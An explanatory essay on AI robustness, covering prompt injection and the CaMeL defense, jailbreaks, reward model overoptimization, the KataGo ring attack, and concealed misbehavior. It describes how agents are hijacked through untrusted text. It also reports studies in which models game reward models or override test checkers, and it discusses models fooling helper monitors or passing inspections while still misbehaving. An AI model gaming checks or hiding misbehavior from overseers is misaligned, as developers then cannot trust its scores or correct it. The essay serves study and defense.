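People don't always adopt a remedy just because it exists, and Anderson argues that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical difficulties do. One of his examples is fraud at cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer, which made disputes almost impossible to win. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered widespread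 fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security.

Software companies had reasons to put security off. In many software markets, the first product to become popular attracts developers and is then hard to displace. Anderson describes the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considers it perfectly rational for the company. Security checks also made work harder for outside developers, whom the company needed to attract.

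Rust spread within Android partly because it didn't impose that burden. According to Vander Stoep, Google's developers spend about 25% less time reviewing a change in Rust than one in C++. They also undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of that size. Google is promoting Rust, so it has some reason to present the figures favorably, but it compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers.

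Buyers can't reward good security if they can't recognize it. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which half the used cars in a market are worth $3,000 and half $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers at first offer $2,000, so owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the price falls to $1,000. A company choosing an AI agent has a similar problem, because developers publish different tests of prompt injection or none at all. Independent comparisons would help, but Anderson warns that sellers who pay for their own evaluations tend to look for the most lenient evaluator.

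These incentives are probably better for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. A business that loses data to a hijacked agent can sue the supplier or switch to another. When someone uses a jailbroken chatbot to hurt a stranger, the victim usually isn't the developer's customer. Anderson describes a similar case, in which computer owners might pay $100 to protect their own machines but not even $1 to stop those machines from being used to attack Amazon.

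Governments can supply the missing incentive. The export restrictions on Claude Fable 5 made a jailbreak very expensive for Anthropic within days. Anderson's *Security Economics*, a later history of the field, reports that the European Union has adopted studies of cybercrime and infrastructure vulnerability as policy. Arguments about incentives have therefore had some influence.

### Is prompt injection like SQL injection?

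SQL injection and prompt injection look alike because in both, a system follows an outsider's text as an instruction when it should treat it as data. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that the NCSC had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future". David C now thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar fix.

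A database handles instructions and data differently, so a parameterized query can keep them separate. A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark text from outside sources or train the model to ignore instructions in it, but David C argues that these methods try to impose a distinction that the model doesn't have. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

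He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special permissions that can be tricked into misusing them for someone who lacks them. Developers can usually repair such a program, but he thinks they can only limit the harm from a language model. His main advice is to use ordinary software, not a language model, to restrict what the system can do. As a simple rule, he recommends that a model reading someone's text have no more permissions than that person. An assistant that reads emails from strangers would then have no access to sensitive tools.

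David C's argument is convincing for a single model that reads everything and chooses every action. It doesn't rule out a reliable boundary elsewhere in the system, and he cites with approval research that tries to build one.

### How CaMeL restricts an agent

CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, puts the security boundary outside the language model. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague. One model receives only this request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarized and emails the summary. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary but can't use any tools.

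If the notes contain a hidden instruction to email someone else, the program has no step that does so. The instruction can still distort the summary, and outside text can influence which of several planned steps the program takes. So CaMeL can also apply rules to each action, such as a ban on sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to see it.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents in which a coordinator gives work to specialists. They didn't turn on the extra rules, so the results reflect only the fixed plan. They tested each of five models on 949 tasks containing an attack. On average, the attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it.

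The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent passed on outside text as part of another agent's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such team with a source of untrusted text has this weakness, even if each agent is secure by itself. Their remedy closely resembles a parameterized query. An agent sends instructions and outside data to the next agent separately, and the software blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded.

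The protection made the agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks without attacks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating instructions from data between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest. Much of the difficulty arises because the planning model has to write a program that handles a tool's output before seeing that output.

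In this test, CaMeL looks like a poor trade for the strongest models, because even without it the attacks succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. But the benchmark's attacks didn't adapt to the defense, and GPT-5.5 did much worse in Gray Swan's tests. A better reason to use CaMeL is that its fixed plan doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack, so it should also work against attacks nobody has tried, provided the surrounding software has no bugs. The test wasn't fully independent, since one of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, had helped design CaMeL.

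Some tasks don't fit this design. If a user tells an assistant to follow the instructions in an email, a developer can limit which actions the assistant may take, but can't separate instructions from data, because the email supplies the instructions.

Developers may therefore be able to prevent most serious harm from prompt injection in systems that perform predictable tasks, but it is less certain that they will. Programmers took more than a decade to adopt parameterized queries, which had almost no drawbacks, whereas CaMeL makes an agent fail at some tasks it could otherwise complete. David C thinks a wave of breaches like the one around 2010 may follow if companies add language models to most applications without planning for prompt injection.

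### What the cases predict for jailbreaks

CaMeL doesn't protect against jailbreaks, because it trusts the user's request, and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. A developer can't divide that request into safe instructions and suspect data. If someone asks how a toxin works, the same words make the request potentially harmful and useful to a medical student. Whether an answer is harmful depends on how detailed it is, what the person wants it for and what they already know.

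Unlike the flaws that computer security has dealt with successfully, jailbreaks therefore have no exact definition and no remedy that works for the whole class. ICLR Blogposts recommends learning from the history of research on buffer overflows, but warns that patching a particular jailbreak doesn't fix the underlying vulnerability.

Spam is probably the best guide to how jailbreak defense will develop. It suggests that filters will keep improving, that attackers will keep finding ways around them, and that large providers with plenty of traffic to learn from will have the best protection. Imperfect filters may be good enough for fraud and other misuse that depends on volume. They are much less reassuring for biological weapons, where one success could cause great harm.

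These cases are fairly strong evidence against a complete fix in the next few years, because they show what such fixes have required as well as how long they took. They are much weaker evidence about how fast partial protection will improve. Four well-known problems are a small sample, and most of them turned out fairly well for defenders. Adding phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords, would make the record look worse. Phishing also resembles a jailbreak more closely than these four problems do, because it works by misleading someone's judgment.

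On the other hand, a developer that runs its own chatbot can adopt a fix much faster than the software industry did. Thousands of companies had to change their habits to reduce buffer overflows, and much of the old code is still in use. Anthropic took less than three weeks to add a classifier against the Amazon researchers' technique for every Fable 5 user. Models with published weights are more like the old code, because nobody can update all the copies.

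For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to restricting an agent's permissions is restricting what it can teach. Developers can leave dangerous material out of its training data or offer its most sensitive abilities only to vetted customers. Neither method requires a filter to recognize every harmful request, though a capable model might work out some of the missing material. If a remedy for jailbreaks is ever found that works as well as parameterized queries do against SQL injection, it seems more likely to come from restrictions like these than from a better filter.

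## Is robustness typical of AI safety or a special case?

The slow progress on robustness is a good guide to safety problems in which an attacker or a training process keeps searching for a system's failures, but a poor one to failures that turn up in ordinary use. Training can find weaknesses, especially in the models and tests that developers use to score other models. Developers can stop or redirect their own training but not an attacker, so some of the problems that come from training should be easier to manage than jailbreaks.

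### Why robustness might be a special case

An attacker adapts to each defense and needs only one success, so the defender has to plan for the worst input rather than the typical one. Many other safety aims don't involve an attacker. When a chatbot invents a legal citation or gives careless medical advice, the user usually wanted a good answer.

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 conversations and has a million conversations a day. If better training halves the rate, harmful answers fall from 100 a day to 50. But an attacker who can make 100,000 independent attempts still has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once, down from nearly 100%.

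Measured rates of compliance with harmful requests differ just as sharply between plain requests and attacks. In Luo and Han's tests, GPT-4o helped with 7% of harmful requests when asked plainly and 98% under the most effective attack. On Claude Sonnet 4, searching for a better way to disguise a harmful request also worked far better than repeating it plainly.

Newer models are harder to compare, because results with and without an attack often cover different subjects. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's refusal figure covers biology, while the UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreak was for cybersecurity. All these tests use harmful requests, which most users never make, so the rate of harm in ordinary use should be even lower.

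On the special-case view, a decade of failed image defenses doesn't show that developers will struggle to make AI reliable for people who want it to work reliably. Carlini gives part of the reason in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. If an attacker can't make a model misbehave, chance won't either. But a model that is reliable in ordinary use can still be vulnerable to attack, because the attack may depend on an input that would never occur by accident.

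Carlini doesn't hold the special-case view. He expects alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, to be harder than his own field because its goals are harder to define and measure. But he advises researchers to choose problems they can solve without also solving adversarial examples, which assumes that some safety problems are of this kind.

### How training exploits a flawed reward model

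The argument that robustness is typical of AI safety starts from how developers train chatbots. Developers can't write a formula for a good answer, so they ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to raise its score from the reward model. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores highest, including answers that the reward model overrates.

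Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much damage this can do. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against one of the smaller models and tracked the true reward.

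They did this with reinforcement learning and with a simpler method called best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With both methods, the true reward first rose and then fell, even as the score from the smaller model went on rising. For best-of-n, the true reward follows

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}.$$

d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. (For reinforcement learning, the formula has log d inside the bracket in place of d.) If α is 1 and β is 0.25, keeping the best of 10 answers gives a true reward of 0.83, and keeping the best of 150 gives 1.00. The best of 60,000 gives only 0.66, although the reward model scores it highest. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the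 results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues show that simple random noise in the scores would not explain the fall. Picking the top scorer also picks answers that scored well by chance, but this would only slow the gains. If the noise is independent, normally distributed and as variable as the true reward, half of any increase in score is still real. The true reward fell, so either the noise was not both independent and normally distributed, or the reward model was systematically wrong about the answers that optimization favored.

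Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of data, so a developer can't use their results to work out how many human comparisons would be enough. A more capable chatbot didn't exploit the reward model any faster, at least at the two sizes Gao and colleagues compared. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak true reward at almost the same distance from where they started.

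More recent work has found similar weaknesses in much larger systems. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a method for training one model to write poor answers that a reward model scores highly. The method worked against reward models with up to 340 billion parameters. Adding those answers to a reward model's training data made the reward model harder to exploit, much as adversarial training makes image classifiers harder to fool.

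Replacing the reward model with a program that checks answers doesn't remove the incentive to exploit the scoring. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives models multi-step tasks with tools and records how often they exploit the scoring instead of doing the work. It compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a closely related model that had much more reinforcement learning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites exploit rates of 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, but calls the comparison suggestive and warns that such rates depend heavily on the tasks and the software around the model.

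Such habits can also spread beyond the setting where a model learned them. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained open models on tasks they could pass by overriding the program that checked their work. The models then cheated more on a separate set of programming problems, mostly by writing code that produced the expected answers to the visible tests. Between 5% and 40% of the solutions that passed those tests looked like exploits. The models learned to look for weaknesses entirely through training, without anyone attacking them.

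### When one model checks another

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Gleave generalizes the argument. Most plans for aligning a powerful AI system rely on "helper" models to train it or check its behavior. If the helpers are as easy to fool as today's models, the main system can score well by fooling them. Improving its score then amounts to attacking the helpers, even if nobody intends it.

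The danger depends on how strongly training rewards the main system for fooling its helper. Gleave rates the risk as high for RLHF and for schemes in which AI systems help people judge work too complex to judge alone. He rates it lower for imitation learning, in which a model only copies human examples, and for tools that inspect a model without training it. These ratings are subjective, and so are his odds that the robustness problem gets solved. In 2023 he gave a 20% chance that it would be solved before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. He used a lenient standard, under which the problem is solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

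A commenter on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives the best reply to this argument. Developers can keep collecting human judgments during training. When the chatbot finds an answer that fools the reward model, people rate it poorly and the reward model learns from their ratings, so it needs to be accurate only about the answers the chatbot currently gives, not every possible answer. In the commenter's view, poor robustness just means that developers need more human feedback, and the amount needed seems to be falling as models improve.

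Gleave largely accepts this for ordinary RLHF, and the experiments by Gao and colleagues don't contradict it, because their reward models never received corrections. But he thinks it could still take too much work if people have to correct most exploits one by one. People also can't correct answers that are too complex for them to judge. His main worry is that a model rewarded for bad behavior, even briefly, might develop a tendency toward it, which later training would teach the model to hide instead of removing. The commenter doubts that occasionally exploiting a reward model would do much lasting harm, and this seems to be the deepest disagreement between the two.

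Evidence has since settled one of their smaller disputes. The commenter had suggested that direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on human comparisons without a separate reward model, should remove the problem. Gleave guessed that it would only hide it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with methods of this type, and the formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning described it well. The study used GPT-4 to judge answers, which is an imperfect measure of their true quality.

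Gleave also concedes that a safe system may not need to resist every attack. He imagines a self-driving car that earns 1 point for arriving, earns 3 for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs, and loses 10 for crashing. Someone with stickers could waste the passengers' time, but the car would still avoid crashes. He therefore prefers designs that limit the damage when a helper fails, such as several independent checks, over waiting for robust helpers. This approach resembles restricting an AI agent's permissions, as in CaMeL.

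Gleave's more recent optimism about defending chatbots rests partly on developers' ability to monitor a model's reasoning and internal states, according to The Cognitive Revolution. But this optimism is about attacks by outsiders. It doesn't directly answer his 2023 worry, because the monitors are also helpers and would become targets if developers trained models to satisfy them.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

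The board game Go should be an unusually favorable setting for robustness because the rules are exact, a player can only place a stone or pass, and programs learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to beat them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose to attack KataGo, the strongest public Go program, because they expected it to be hard to exploit.

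KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. The researchers measure the amount of search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. They trained an adversary by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could see how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but not the network's weights.

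The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. They then repeated the attack on the repaired program, with a much more serious result.

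In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary led KataGo to build a large group in the shape of a ring and then captured it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well beyond human strength. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

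This adversary was a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its method from its games and used it to win over 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. Other people have since used the method against several leading Go programs.

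Finding the flaw took far more computing power than most attackers have. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100, a chip for AI training. Wang and colleagues estimated this at 14% of KataGo's training compute, but a later estimate of KataGo's training compute lowers the share to 10%.

### Why three defenses failed

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary was soon winning almost no games. After further training, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the updated program at 4,096 visits.

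Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense again in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, after KataGo had trained with it for much longer. They also tried nine rounds in which an adversary and KataGo took turns adapting to each other. Their third defense replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the flaw. The table shows how each version did against newly trained adversaries. Compute is the adversary's total compute as a share of its target's.

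| Target | Attack | Compute | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Tricks it into giving away two stones | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary, small group inside the ring | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
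| KataGo after nine rounds | New adversary, long ring | 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 467% | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The vision transformer's figure looks odd because the researchers trained it only briefly and the total for its adversary includes the compute used for the original 2022 attack. Adapting that attack took about 410 chip-days, less than the 563 they used to train the transformer.

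The defenses helped somewhat. KataGo resisted almost every attack it had trained on, and the 4% result shows that one new attack failed when KataGo searched further. But KataGo didn't reliably learn that all the rings are the same trick, which people can easily recognize. Tseng and colleagues suspect that practicing only against itself left the program with a narrow understanding of the game. They also found that searching for attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them, so a way to find attacks with less compute might make the defense work.

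The Go experiments support parts of both positions. KataGo came out in 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before they did. Enthusiasts and professionals could use the program for years without the flaws mattering, as the special-case view would predict. But the attack came from an ordinary training process that rewarded winning and required neither malicious intent nor an understanding of Go, and KataGo's great strength didn't protect it. A chatbot trained against a flawed reward model is in much the same position as the adversary, although it starts with far more knowledge.

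Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Gleave co-wrote both papers, so they aren't independent evidence for his broader argument. But the main finding is secure, because KataGo's lead developer and many other people have confirmed the ring attack.

### Comparing five safety problems

The table rates five problems on the features that made robustness difficult or easy to study. "Concealed misbehavior" means a model behaves well when it expects to be checked and pursues other aims when it doesn't. The ratings are judgments, and some will differ between systems.

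| Problem | Searching opponent | Worst-case standard | Clear definition | Cheap measurement | Commercial incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image robustness | Yes, an attack program | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Weak for most products |
| Jailbreak defense | Yes, people and programs | Yes for severe harm | No | No, good tests need experts | Moderate and growing |
| Harmful answers in ordinary use | No | Usually not | Partly | Yes, by sampling | Strong |
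| Reward exploitation | Yes, the training process | Only for answers training can reach | Partly | Only if the real goal is easy to check | Strong if users notice |
| Concealed misbehavior | Possibly the model itself | Yes | Partly | No | Weak until it causes visible harm |

A clear definition lets researchers tell whether they are making progress on a problem, although the problem may still be hard, as image robustness shows. Schwinn and colleagues argue that jailbreak research has inherited the difficulties of measuring alignment, including ambiguous standards for success. Poor measurement may therefore be more typical of AI safety than the need to defend against human attackers.

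The record on adversarial robustness should hardly change expectations about harmful answers in ordinary use. Developers can sample real conversations, fix the most common failures and measure the improvement, and customers have good reason to want them to. *Safetywashing* also found that more capable models did much better on confusing but unaltered photographs, though not on jailbreaks. The main exception is a failure that someone learns to trigger on purpose, because it then becomes a security problem.

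Reward exploitation deserves more caution. The record suggests that a fixed reward model or test will have exploitable flaws, and that doing well on ordinary answers doesn't show how well it will hold up when a model trains against it. Developers should therefore attack their reward models before relying on them, much as the retests attacked image defenses. But they don't have to keep fixing flaws forever. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a developer who stopped training when true reward peaked would have kept all the improvement. Recognizing that peak is hard outside the laboratory because it requires a trustworthy measure of what people want.

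The comparison is less certain for concealed misbehavior. A model under inspection usually can't try thousands of ways to hide its misbehavior and see which one works, so it lacks an advantage that most attackers have. Developers could accidentally supply that advantage by retraining a model each time it fails an inspection and releasing the first version that passes. If every version still misbehaves and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 64%. Reserving one inspection whose results never influence training decisions would reduce this danger.

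Poor robustness could even help the inspectors. In the discussion of Gleave's post, the commenter notes that a model that is easy to jailbreak may have trouble keeping secrets from people trying to expose it, and Gleave agrees that weaknesses in the main system can be useful in this way. An inspector looking for a model's hidden aims needs only one jailbreak to work.
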